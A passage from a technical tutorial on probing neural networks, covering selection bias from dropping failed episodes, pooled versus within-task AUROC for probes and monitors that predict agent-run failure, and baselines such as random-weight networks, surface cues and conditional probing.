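The researcher doesn't need to know which successes these are. She averages A's memory scores twice, once without the lowest 37 per cent and once without the highest 37 per cent. A's average in the episodes that both agents would complete must lie between these two results, which here are 90 and 72.5. Subtracting B's 85 puts A's lead between −12.5 and 5 points. The true value of 5 is at the upper limit because A's scores in the hard episodes were its lowest.

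This method depends only on the difference between the two success rates, so it can work even when many outcomes are missing. In week 90 of the Job Corps trial, about 54 per cent of people had no wage, but Lee's estimated bounds on the effect were 4.2 and 4.3 per cent. The two employment rates must have been almost the same that week.

Zhang and Rubin's bounds don't need the one-directional assumption. As Lee explains, they are informative only if the two success rates add up to more than 1, because otherwise the two sets of successes may not overlap. The success rates of agents A and B add up to 1.55, so both must succeed in at least 55 per cent of the episodes. Trimming both sets of scores to that share puts A's lead between −14.1 and 5 points.

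Bounds that rely on a false assumption can exclude the true effect. Some patients in Rubin's trial survive only without the drug, which violates the one-directional assumption. Bounds that rely on it run from −150 to 0, but the true effect is +200. With agents, a single episode that B completes and A fails refutes the assumption, so it can be tested on any episodes that both have attempted.

Rubin prefers to use facts recorded before the treatment, such as the patients' health at the start. For a navigation episode, the obvious choice is the shortest distance from start to goal, which ranged from 1.2 to 30 metres in the blind-agent study. Comparing agents within bands of similar distance removes much of the difference in difficulty. The length of the path an agent took is unsuitable because it depends on how well the agent performed.

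### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers who study language models make a similar exclusion when they keep only the questions that a model answers correctly. Their usual reason is sensible, since they want to find out how a model does a task and so look for cases in which it succeeds.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used a filter of this kind in a study of letter counting. They gave language models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the right count was equally often 1, 2 or 3. The models' accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer every time, typically 1.

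In one experiment, the researchers copied activations from a clean prompt into a run on an altered prompt with a different word or letter. They measured how far this restored the model's preference for the clean prompt's answer:

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_clean − Δ_altered).

Here Δ is the model's raw score for the right count minus the average of its scores for the two strongest wrong ones. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which Δ_clean was above 0 and exceeded Δ_altered by more than 0.5. A filter like this is necessary because the fraction is meaningless when its denominator is near zero. But it limits the results to prompts on which the model already leaned towards the right count. If a model nearly always answers 1, many of these will be prompts where the right count is 1, and the experiment may locate what makes the model answer 1 rather than a mechanism for counting.

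The same filter does more harm in a probing study. On the items it keeps, the model's answer equals the true count, so a probe trained and tested only on those items might read either the count or the model's upcoming answer, and we could not tell which from its score. If the model always answered 1, every remaining item would have the label 1, and a probe could score 100 per cent by always predicting 1, without using the activations.

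Studying only the wrong answers can also mislead. Datta and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to its earlier layers to get a provisional answer from each. For prompts that the models got wrong, the researchers tracked the probability of the model's final answer minus that of the right one. This gap widened in the last layers, and they concluded that those layers suppress the right answer. But the gap must end above zero, because they selected prompts where a wrong answer ended up more probable than the right one. If the early layers give both answers little probability, the gap must grow later, even if nothing suppresses the right answer. A fall in the right answer's own probability would be better evidence of suppression.

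### Information that is present when the output is wrong

A model's errors are useful to a probing study because they are cases where the correct answer differs from the model's output. If a probe recovers the correct answer on questions that the model gets wrong, it can't simply be reading the model's output.

Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the count from the activations at the last token of the word. These were right more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers, on words that the probes had not trained on. The researchers report that the count was decodable even when the model's answer was wrong. Their main results average over all words, but averages alone imply a minimum. If a probe is right on a share P of the items and the model on a share C, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors is at least

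(P − C) / (1 − C).

This is what remains if the probe is right on every item that the model gets right. With P = 0.80 and C = 0.33, the minimum is 0.70. It is only a rough guide here, because the formula assumes that P and C were measured on the same items, but the probe data also included words without the letter in question.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, used probes to find where models that answer questions about pictures go wrong. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a projection converts the vectors into input for a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers trained linear probes at each stage and compared them with the written answers. The last two columns below apply the formula to their averages, assuming that the probes and the answers were scored on the same pictures. All figures are percentages.

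| Model and task | Probe after projection | Probe at language model's output | Written answer | Minimum on errors, after projection | Minimum on errors, at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, common objects (Pascal VOC) | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 95 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NEXT 7B, dog breeds | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 81 | 9 |
| LLaVA-NEXT 7B, counting objects | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 77 | 0 |

InstructBLIP's errors arise very late in its processing. For at least 83 per cent of the pictures it mislabelled, a probe could still recover the right object from the language model's output vectors. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the model captures the answer but fails to generate it as text.

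Information about the dog breeds is easy to decode from the language model's input but hard to decode from its output. The language model may have discarded it or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Chandhok and colleagues also averaged the output vectors over all tokens, which could dilute information held in only a few of them.

In the counting result, the probe at the output and the model's written answers have the same average accuracy, but they could be wrong on exactly the same pictures or on completely different ones. A table of four counts would settle this: how often both are right, both are wrong, only the probe is right, and only the model is right.

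The probe learned from labelled pictures which name belongs to which kind of dog, but LLaVA-NEXT may never have learned this. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17 per cent of the samples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. The model could represent a beagle and a basset hound differently without connecting either to its name, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model has learned the breed's name but fails to output it. For the same reason, the letter-counting probes show that the count can be decoded, but not that the models "compute the correct answer internally", as Datta and colleagues put it.

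### What to report

Readers can judge a probe's average only if the study states which attempts it covers. A study should report:

1. How many episodes or questions the system attempted, how many it failed, and how it failed (for example, by running out of time or by stopping in the wrong place).
2. The rule for dropping attempts, which system's failures trigger it, and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw any probe scores.
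3. The number of episodes behind each average, and the system's own score on those same episodes.
4. For comparisons between systems, the scores on the episodes that all of them completed.
5. The probe's score on failed attempts wherever a label exists, with their number. With only 50 failures, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points.
6. Separate scores for information that the system met and information that it didn't.
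7. The range of values that the average could take if the missing attempts had the worst or best possible scores, or an explanation of why no score would make sense for them.

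## Probes that predict failure

Researchers train some probes to predict, from an agent's activations partway through a run, whether the run will fail, so that someone can stop it and avoid wasting computation. These probes often score well, but they can do so either by recognising that the task is hard or by detecting that this particular run is going wrong. A warning based only on the task's difficulty is no reason to stop the run and try the same task again, because the next run would get the same warning.

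### Twenty runs of two tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi et al.) illustrates the difference with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy task nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that used only these failure rates would give every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9.

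Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task (9 runs) | Easy task (9 runs) | 81 | Right |
| Easy task (1 run) | Easy task (9 runs) | 9 | Tied |
| Hard task (9 runs) | Hard task (1 run) | 9 | Tied |
| Easy task (1 run) | Hard task (1 run) | 1 | Wrong |

The AUROC is therefore (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90, even though the predictor has no information about how a run is going. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

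### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. Within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same system. If task u has Pᵤ failed runs, Nᵤ successful runs and an AUROC of Aᵤ, then

A_within = Σ PᵤNᵤAᵤ / Σ PᵤNᵤ.

Tasks that the system always solves or always fails contribute no pairs. The pooled score is a weighted average of the within-task score and the score on pairs from different tasks:

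A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross, with w = Σ PᵤNᵤ / (Σ Pᵤ · Σ Nᵤ).

In the Django example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82 = 0.988, or 81.5/82 = 0.994 if the wrong pair counts as a tie.

 

In a real benchmark w is far smaller. With T tasks, each attempted equally often, w can't exceed 1/T, and extra attempts per task don't raise it. For 500 tasks, at most 0.2 per cent of the pairs come from the same task. A probe that went from guessing to perfect ranking within every task, with nothing else changed, would gain at most 0.001 in pooled AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that the logit gap, a measure of a language model's certainty, had an AUROC of 0.583 for answers to the same question and 0.801 for answers to different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, because about 99 per cent of the pairs compared answers to different questions.

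If a study has only one attempt per task, w is zero. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that difficulty alone could then produce any pooled score. Di Cicco's probe for working code read only the prompt's activations, which would be the same for every attempt at a task, so its AUROC of 0.881 can only reflect differences between tasks.

Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem from the first few tokens of its reasoning. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 when answers to all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when answers were compared within the same problem. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.873.

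### What repeated attempts show about agents

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues applied this comparison to several large collections of agent runs, mostly on programming tasks. In the collections where they report the share, over 99.93 per cent of the pairs contained runs from different tasks or models. The table shows their results for 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models. The predictors in every row but the last used observable behaviour up to a given turn, such as message lengths and errors.

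| Information used | Runs scored | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of the task and model only | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Existing monitors did no better early on. Automata had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn. EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.500 at that point and was still between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step.

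Failures were easier to predict in weaker agents. Across 17 models in another collection, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66). AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues don't claim that capability caused the decline.

### The hidden-state probes and their controls

An agent's activations might contain signs of failure that its behaviour doesn't show. To test this, researchers used two open models that had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They replayed the recorded tokens through each model and stored the activations at the last token after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. Linear probes on these activations had average within-task AUROCs of 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. Only one configuration, at 0.551, remained significant after correction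 for the number of tests.

As a positive control, the researchers gave the pipeline a feature that encoded the outcome, and it scored 1.000. The negative controls, random noise and shuffled labels, scored near chance. The researchers conclude that an incapable probe doesn't explain the weak results.

The controls show that the pipeline can find an obvious signal and doesn't report one where none exists, but not that it could find a faint signal spread over 2,048 activations. A more demanding positive control would plant a weak signal, with a within-task AUROC of perhaps 0.60, and check whether the probe recovers it. For one model, the researchers calculated an 80 per cent chance of detecting a within-task AUROC of about 0.554. That calculation accounts for the noise from having only 142 usable tasks, but not for the possibility that the probe fails to learn what the activations contain.

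Ordinary training may also teach a probe to detect task difficulty, because it can reduce its loss most easily by using differences between tasks. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes a remedy in which each task's average activation is subtracted before the probe is fitted, leaving only differences between attempts. Bulut tested a probe for such differences and found a small average signal, concentrated in three problems that the model rarely failed. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained a behavioural predictor directly on pairs from the same task, and it reached only 0.547 after five turns.

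The models' activations contained plenty of information about the task. Probes decoded the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and the length of the run so far with an R² of up to 0.98. For one of the models, the researchers trained a predictor on only the position in tokens, its logarithm and the number of turns. Its pooled AUROC was 0.029 to 0.093 higher than the best activation probe's at every checkpoint, but its AUROC within tasks was only 0.502 to 0.503.

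Probes can sometimes distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a model that runs its layers several times for each token. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74 per cent of the time. This result rests on only 73 pairs, and the same test was inconclusive on school maths problems and on a second version of the model. A fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text also contained much of the information.

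### When stopping a run pays

A monitor must be quite accurate to save anything, because it sometimes stops runs that would have succeeded. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget, using artificial monitors whose within-task AUROC they could set. Stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55.

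These thresholds depend on the policy the monitor is compared with, and a weaker monitor might be worth using if that policy were less efficient. The policy without a monitor already favoured tasks that looked easy and likely to use few tokens, based partly on another model's success rates. In one test with 2 million tokens, this kind of policy solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn. A predictor of difficulty can therefore be very useful for choosing tasks, even if it can't identify a failing run.

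### Aborting episodes by probe

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, report much more encouraging results from a system that stops agents early. They tested three small language models in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The system works as follows:

1. A separate linear probe for each of the first six rounds reads the activations at the end of the agent's action and predicts whether the episode will fail.
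2. The system stops the episode if the predicted risk exceeds that round's threshold.
3. The researchers choose the six thresholds together, on tasks kept apart from the test tasks, so that a target share of the episodes that would succeed survives all six checks.

With a target of 90 per cent, the system saved up to 60.2 per cent of the generated tokens. In TextCraft, the probe for one model had an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round.

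Each round's probe is trained and scored only on episodes that are still running. These are the right episodes for deciding whether to stop, but the set changes from round to round, and over a third of the episodes end within two rounds. The AUROC can therefore rise or fall even if the probe learns nothing new. Suppose 100 episodes consist of 40 easy ones that all succeed, 30 medium ones of which half succeed, and 30 impossible ones. A probe that distinguishes only these three difficulty levels has an AUROC of 0.95. If the easy episodes finish first, its AUROC on the remaining 60 drops to 0.83, whereas if the medium ones finish first, it rises to 1.

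Researchers can separate such changes from real gains in information by scoring the same episodes at every round. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues did this with the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the loss of shorter runs can't explain that increase. Ruan and colleagues don't report results for a fixed set of episodes. Their comparisons between activations and behaviour are safer, because both predictors are scored on the same episodes at each round.

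Their results don't show whether the probes detect failing runs or just hard tasks. They split the data by task, but a probe can still classify a new task as hard. They compared the probes with behavioural features, including the length of the text so far, but not with a predictor given only the task. With eight attempts per task in TextCraft and four in WebShop, they could have calculated within-task AUROC, but they report only pooled figures.

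The token savings are real either way, but the 90 per cent target can hide what the system gives up. In the Django example, stopping all ten runs of the hard task would meet the target exactly, because nine of the ten successes came from the easy task. This would halve the number of runs without needing a probe, but the agent would never solve the hard task. Ruan and colleagues' probes may do better, especially as their agents were small models, whose failures seem easier to detect, but we can't tell from their published figures.

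### Finding the step that went wrong

A more specific question is where a failed run went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied this in two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. They cut each incorrect solution at many points and let the model continue from each one several times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the chance of recovery, V_t, after step t. The failing step is the first one after which the chance never again exceeds 0.1:

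t_fail = min{t : max(V_t, V_t+1, …, V_T) ≤ 0.1}.

If the estimates after steps 0 to 5 are 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0, the failing step is step 4. Step 2 doesn't count because the model could still recover after step 3. In 56 per cent of the smaller model's incorrect solutions and 53 per cent of the larger one's, the chance was at most 0.1 from step 0, before any reasoning. The difficulty of the problem was therefore a better explanation for more than half of the failures than any mistake along the way.

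For solutions with a later failing step, the researchers compared probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L. It predicts step

t = round(f(L − 1)),

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, for example, the rule predicts step 15 in a solution of 21 steps. Failing steps tend to come late, so this is a sensible guess.

A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step. On 2,289 solutions by the smaller model, probes trained to locate the failing step averaged 46.3 per cent under the better of two training settings, and the length rule scored 46.9 per cent. None of the ten probes beat the rule. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimated the chance of recovery at each step. Its two versions scored 42.9 and 40.5 per cent, and the rule scored 50.3 per cent.

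The probes may still have picked up something besides length. Averaging five of them beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 5.0), though the same procedure gave no clear advantage under the other training setting. Two flaws could have made the probes less accurate. The failing steps are uncertain because they were estimated from only 4 to 16 continuations per point. A processing error also shifted the positions at which the researchers read the activations, so for about half of the solutions the vector meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The results are therefore evidence against these probes, but they don't show that the activations lack the information.

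### A procedure for failure probes

1. **Repeat the attempts.** Run the same system on each task several times. If it solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For q = 0.9, this is 34 per cent with four attempts and 65 per cent with ten.
2. **Group by task.** Use a grouped split with each task as one group. If the aim is to detect failing runs, also train a probe on activations from which each task's average has been subtracted.
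3. **Read every run at a fixed turn or token.** A point such as "a quarter of the way through" depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows while it is running. Automata's AUROC was 0.630 at such a point and 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of the run. Report how many runs are still going at each checkpoint, and score one fixed set of runs across checkpoints.
4. **Report within-task AUROC beside the pooled score.** Include w and the number of tasks with both outcomes. To test for significance, shuffle the outcomes within each task. With 100 tasks of ten attempts each, three of them failures, an uninformative probe's within-task AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.02.
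5. **Add a task-only predictor.** When past attempts are available, use the task's failure rate. For the pooled score, leave out the run being scored, so that its own outcome can't help to predict it. Don't use these leave-one-out rates within tasks. In the easy Django task, the failed run would get a rate of 0/9 and each successful run 1/9, so the within-task AUROC would be 0 instead of 0.5. For new tasks, train a predictor on the task description.
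6. **Add a length-only predictor.** For predicting failure, use the number of tokens and turns so far. For locating an error, fit a rule like the one that Subhnil and colleagues used, on separate tasks. Score it on exactly the same runs as the probe.

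## Comparing with baselines

The task-only and length-only predictors of failure are baselines. A baseline is the score a probe reaches when it is given something other than the trained representation, such as the raw input or an untrained network's activations. Each replacement tests something different, so a probe can easily beat one baseline and still lose to another.

### Guessing and the majority label

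The simplest baseline ignores the input and either guesses at random or always predicts the most common label. A probe that does no better than this baseline hasn't decoded any information about the labels from the representation.

This baseline can be strong. In the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, probes predict which way the agent will next push a box off each square, or "never" if it won't push one. A probe that always answered "never" would be right for about 90 per cent of squares, judging by the study's precision and recall figures and assuming that the four directions are about equally common.

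Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by using macro F1. For each label, precision P is the share of the probe's answers with that label that are right, and recall R is the share of the label's true cases that the probe finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels. Always answering "never" gives an F1 of about 0.95 for that label and 0 for the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.19.

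Balanced accuracy has the same advantage. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong et al., 2026) uses it to score probes for properties such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally.

### The raw input

If the same kind of probe does better on a layer than on the raw input, the network has made the property easier to extract, since it can't have added information about the label.

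Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the agent's activations and also on the raw board, where seven numbers describe the contents of each square. These are the macro F1 scores for box pushes, averaged from the per-label scores in their appendix:

| What the probe reads | Raw board | Agent's middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| A 3 by 3 patch around the square | 0.52 | 0.95 |

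The first row makes the agent look better than it should. The baseline probe receives only the contents of one square, without the positions of the walls, the targets or the other boxes, so it gives the same answer for every square with the same contents. It never answered "up", "down" or "left". When it answered "right", it was correct 27 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among four directions. The agent's activations at a square depend on much of the board, because each layer combines neighbouring squares and repeats its computation several times per move. Some of the gap therefore reflects how much information about the board each probe had.

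Widening the patch more than doubled the baseline's score but barely improved the score of the probe on the agent's activations. Bush and colleagues found the same pattern with 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 patches. This is good evidence that the agent stores its plan for a square at the corresponding position in its activations.

Comparing with the raw board can't show whether training produced the plan, because an untrained network of the same design would also spread information across the board. Bush and colleagues provide some evidence by probing copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The scores rose mostly near the beginning. But the labels are the agent's own later moves, so they changed as the agent changed. Replaying the trained agent's games through an untrained network would keep the labels fixed, as in the untrained-memory comparison for the blind navigation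 agent.

### Networks with random weights

A probe of an untrained network often does well because random weights preserve most of the input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix M with k rows, whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/k. For any two inputs x and y, the squared distance after the layer, ‖Mx − My‖², on average equals the squared distance before it, ‖x − y‖². Its standard deviation is √(2/k) times that average, or about 6 per cent for k = 500. Inputs that were far apart therefore stay far apart, and a probe can still distinguish them.

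Random layers can even make a property easier to read. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1, and the label is whether they are equal. No flat boundary separates the two cases. But the sum

max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b)

is 2 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. A wide random layer will probably contain units close to these two, and a linear probe only has to add them up. This may be why Alain and Bengio's untrained layers made handwritten digits easier to classify. Engineers have exploited the effect in "reservoir computing", where they leave a recurrent network's random weights alone and train only a classifier that reads its activations.

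In research on language, this baseline goes back to *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), which compared LSTMs trained on different tasks with one whose weights were random. The probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags) and its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels for how the word combines with its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman also varied how much data the probes trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct tags for the best LSTM layer. The trained network in the table is a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

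| Task | Share of probe's training data | Each word's most common tag | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

The untrained network comes within about 3 points of the language model on part-of-speech tagging when the probe is trained on all the data. When the probe is trained on only 1 per cent of the data, the untrained network is 20 points behind and does worse than simply assigning each word its most common tag.

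Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. A probe can only do this if the representation preserves the neighbouring words, so they trained other probes to identify the word a few positions away. The untrained network did better at this than any trained one. They concluded that the trained networks score higher on tagging because they encode grammatical information, not just because they preserve the words better.

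The amount of data can also reverse a comparison. Some of the networks were autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their input sentence. With all the data, the best autoencoder layer scored 93.1 per cent on parts of speech, slightly below the untrained network's 93.8. With 1 per cent of the data, it scored 82.3 per cent, well above the untrained network's 74.5. Depending on the amount of data, researchers who tested only one amount could have concluded that networks learn nothing about parts of speech from autoencoding or that they learn a good deal.

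Comparing with untrained networks can also correct claims about layers. Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation networks predicted parts of speech better than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in their untrained network (93.7 per cent for the first layer and 90.5 for the second), so the architecture alone can produce it.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that beating an untrained network doesn't show that a representation encodes grammar. The probe might use only the identities of the neighbouring words, which a trained network could store in a form that is easier for the probe to read. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from BERT's vector for that word alone. At the best layers, a probe named the next word correctly 62 per cent of the time and the previous word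 51 per cent of the time. At the input layer, before BERT mixes in any context, accuracy was at most 12 per cent.

Zhang and Bowman's test partly answers this, since their trained networks preserved the neighbouring words less well but still gave better tags. But Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a probe that can't name the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, which would often be almost as useful. The dispute then depends partly on what counts as grammar, since a vector that records that the next word behaves like a verb, but not which verb it is, still records its part of speech. In either case, beating the untrained network shows that training made the tags easier to decode.

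### Simple cues

Surface-feature baselines test whether simple cues, such as word counts, could explain a probe's accuracy. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used several in *Structured but Silent*, which studies whether language models represent what a user's request requires. Each request has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. Linear probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

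The three baselines were classifiers trained on the same 1,600 requests. One used counts of words and word pairs, one also counted short sequences of letters, and one used vectors from E5, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector. On the main test of 920 requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0 per cent of the time. The baselines did so 83.3 to 86.0 per cent of the time, so most of the probes' accuracy could be achieved from the wording alone.

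Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. The probes were right about the label that each request was meant to disguise in 79.1 per cent of cases, and the baselines in 61.8 to 62.3 per cent.

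| Misleading label | Requests | Probe correct | Best baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 77 | 56 | 50 |
| Needs calculation or comparison | 70 | 47 | 39 |
| Changes something in the world | 73 | 71 | 58 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The probe leads by only six requests on the first label, so the evidence is much weaker there than on the third. The probes also did much worse here than on the main test, so they may rely on some of the same cues as the baselines. E5 is the only baseline that could use word order across a whole sentence, and a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

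Choo and colleagues also compared their probes with the models' own answers. When they asked Llama to label the requests, it got all three labels right 68.0 per cent of the time, 26 percentage points below the probes. They describe the information as "structured but silent". However, the probes learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while Llama had a written definition and four examples. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might close the gap.

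A probe can also score well by using a simple cue inside the representation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a linear probe predicted another Sokoban agent's "value", its estimate of future reward, with an R² of 97.7 to 99.7 per cent depending on the layer. A probe that received only the average of the activations over all squares, which doesn't show where anything is on the board, still reached 95.2 to 99.5 per cent. The paper suggests that both probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that almost determines the value. The high score is therefore poor evidence that the agent evaluates the position in detail.

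### Measuring what a representation adds

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide useful information. Suppose a researcher wants to decode whether each of 100 words in a text is a noun or a verb. Eighty of them are always one or the other, and 20, such as "walk", are nouns half the time. A probe given only the word's identity labels the 80 and half of the 20 correctly, so it scores 90 per cent.

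A representation that is a copy of the word's identity also scores 90 per cent. So does a representation that is a single number, 1 if the surrounding words suggest a noun and −1 if they suggest a verb, because it is right for all 20 ambiguous words and for 70 of the other 80. A linear probe that receives this number together with the word's identity can get every word right, by giving a large weight to each word that has only one possible label and using the number to label the ambiguous words.

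| Representation | Alone | Alone, minus word identity | Together with word identity | Gain over word identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the word's identity | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Context signal | 90% | 0 | 100% | 10 points |

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring the last column. If R is the representation, B is the baseline and [B; R] is the two vectors joined end to end, the score is

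Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The zeros fill the place of the representation, so both probes receive vectors of the same length. If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the score estimates the usable information about the label Y that R adds to B:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

Here H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe of the chosen kind V can reach. In the example, knowing the word's identity leaves one bit of uncertainty for 20 of every 100 words, or 0.2 bits per word on average. The context signal removes all of this uncertainty, and the copy removes none.

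Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, a language model with one layer that represents each word separately, followed by two layers that take in context. They used the word layer as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first context layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggested that the network was losing grammatical information. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word alone already provided. In RoBERTa, which has 12 context layers, the information about parts of speech that the word alone doesn't provide also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested. For sentiment and for names of people and places, conditional probing didn't change the pattern across layers.

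In theory the conditional figure cannot be lower than the subtracted one, because the joint probe could ignore B. Yet for sentiment in ELMo's first context layer, the conditional figure was 0.17 bits and the subtracted one 0.18. The estimates must therefore contain small errors, and the remaining gap of 0.02 bits between the layers for parts of speech may be due to such errors.

The baseline B can be any input to a probe. If B is an untrained network's activations, the gain measures what training added to the activations. If B is a nuisance such as prompt length, the method is an alternative to regressing out the nuisance, and it fails in the same way when the nuisance completely determines the label. The joint probe has more inputs than a probe on B alone, so with little data it may overfit and make the gain look too small.

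### A model trained on the property itself

A probe's score also needs an upper reference point. If the labels are noisy or the input doesn't determine them, 70 per cent may be close to the best that anyone could do. Researchers can estimate this by training a whole network directly on the labels, with the same inputs. The probe's score can then be expressed as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

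(probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

For the shape questions in the study by Das and colleagues, the question-only agent can serve as the baseline and the agent trained on the answers as the ceiling. On that scale, the SimCore agent achieved 74 per cent of the possible improvement, or (72 − 4)/(96 − 4).

The ceiling can be set too low, which makes the ratio too high. The agent trained on the answers did worse than SimCore on whether an object exists, so its score can't have been the true limit. A directly trained network may also have too little data to reach the limit.

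### Probes that are language models

Some researchers use a language model as the probe. It receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. This is convenient because researchers don't have to train a separate classifier for each property, but the probe also has a great deal of its own knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two such methods. Patchscopes copies the activation at one token into another run of a language model, whose prompt asks for a description. LIT fine-tunes a model to answer questions about all the activations in a layer. Li and colleagues use "privileged information" to mean what someone can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

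One study compared LIT and Patchscopes with a baseline on questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. The baseline was the same language model, given the original text and the question but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64 per cent accuracy, while Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. For Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68 per cent, LIT 61 per cent and Patchscopes 27 per cent. LIT beat the baseline on two of the six topics for Llama, both about athletes. This could be partly due to the scoring, which required the answer to appear within 20 tokens. LIT's training favours short answers, whereas an ordinary model may not reach the answer within that limit.

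Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text again averaged 64 per cent. So a language-model probe could do as well as LIT by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

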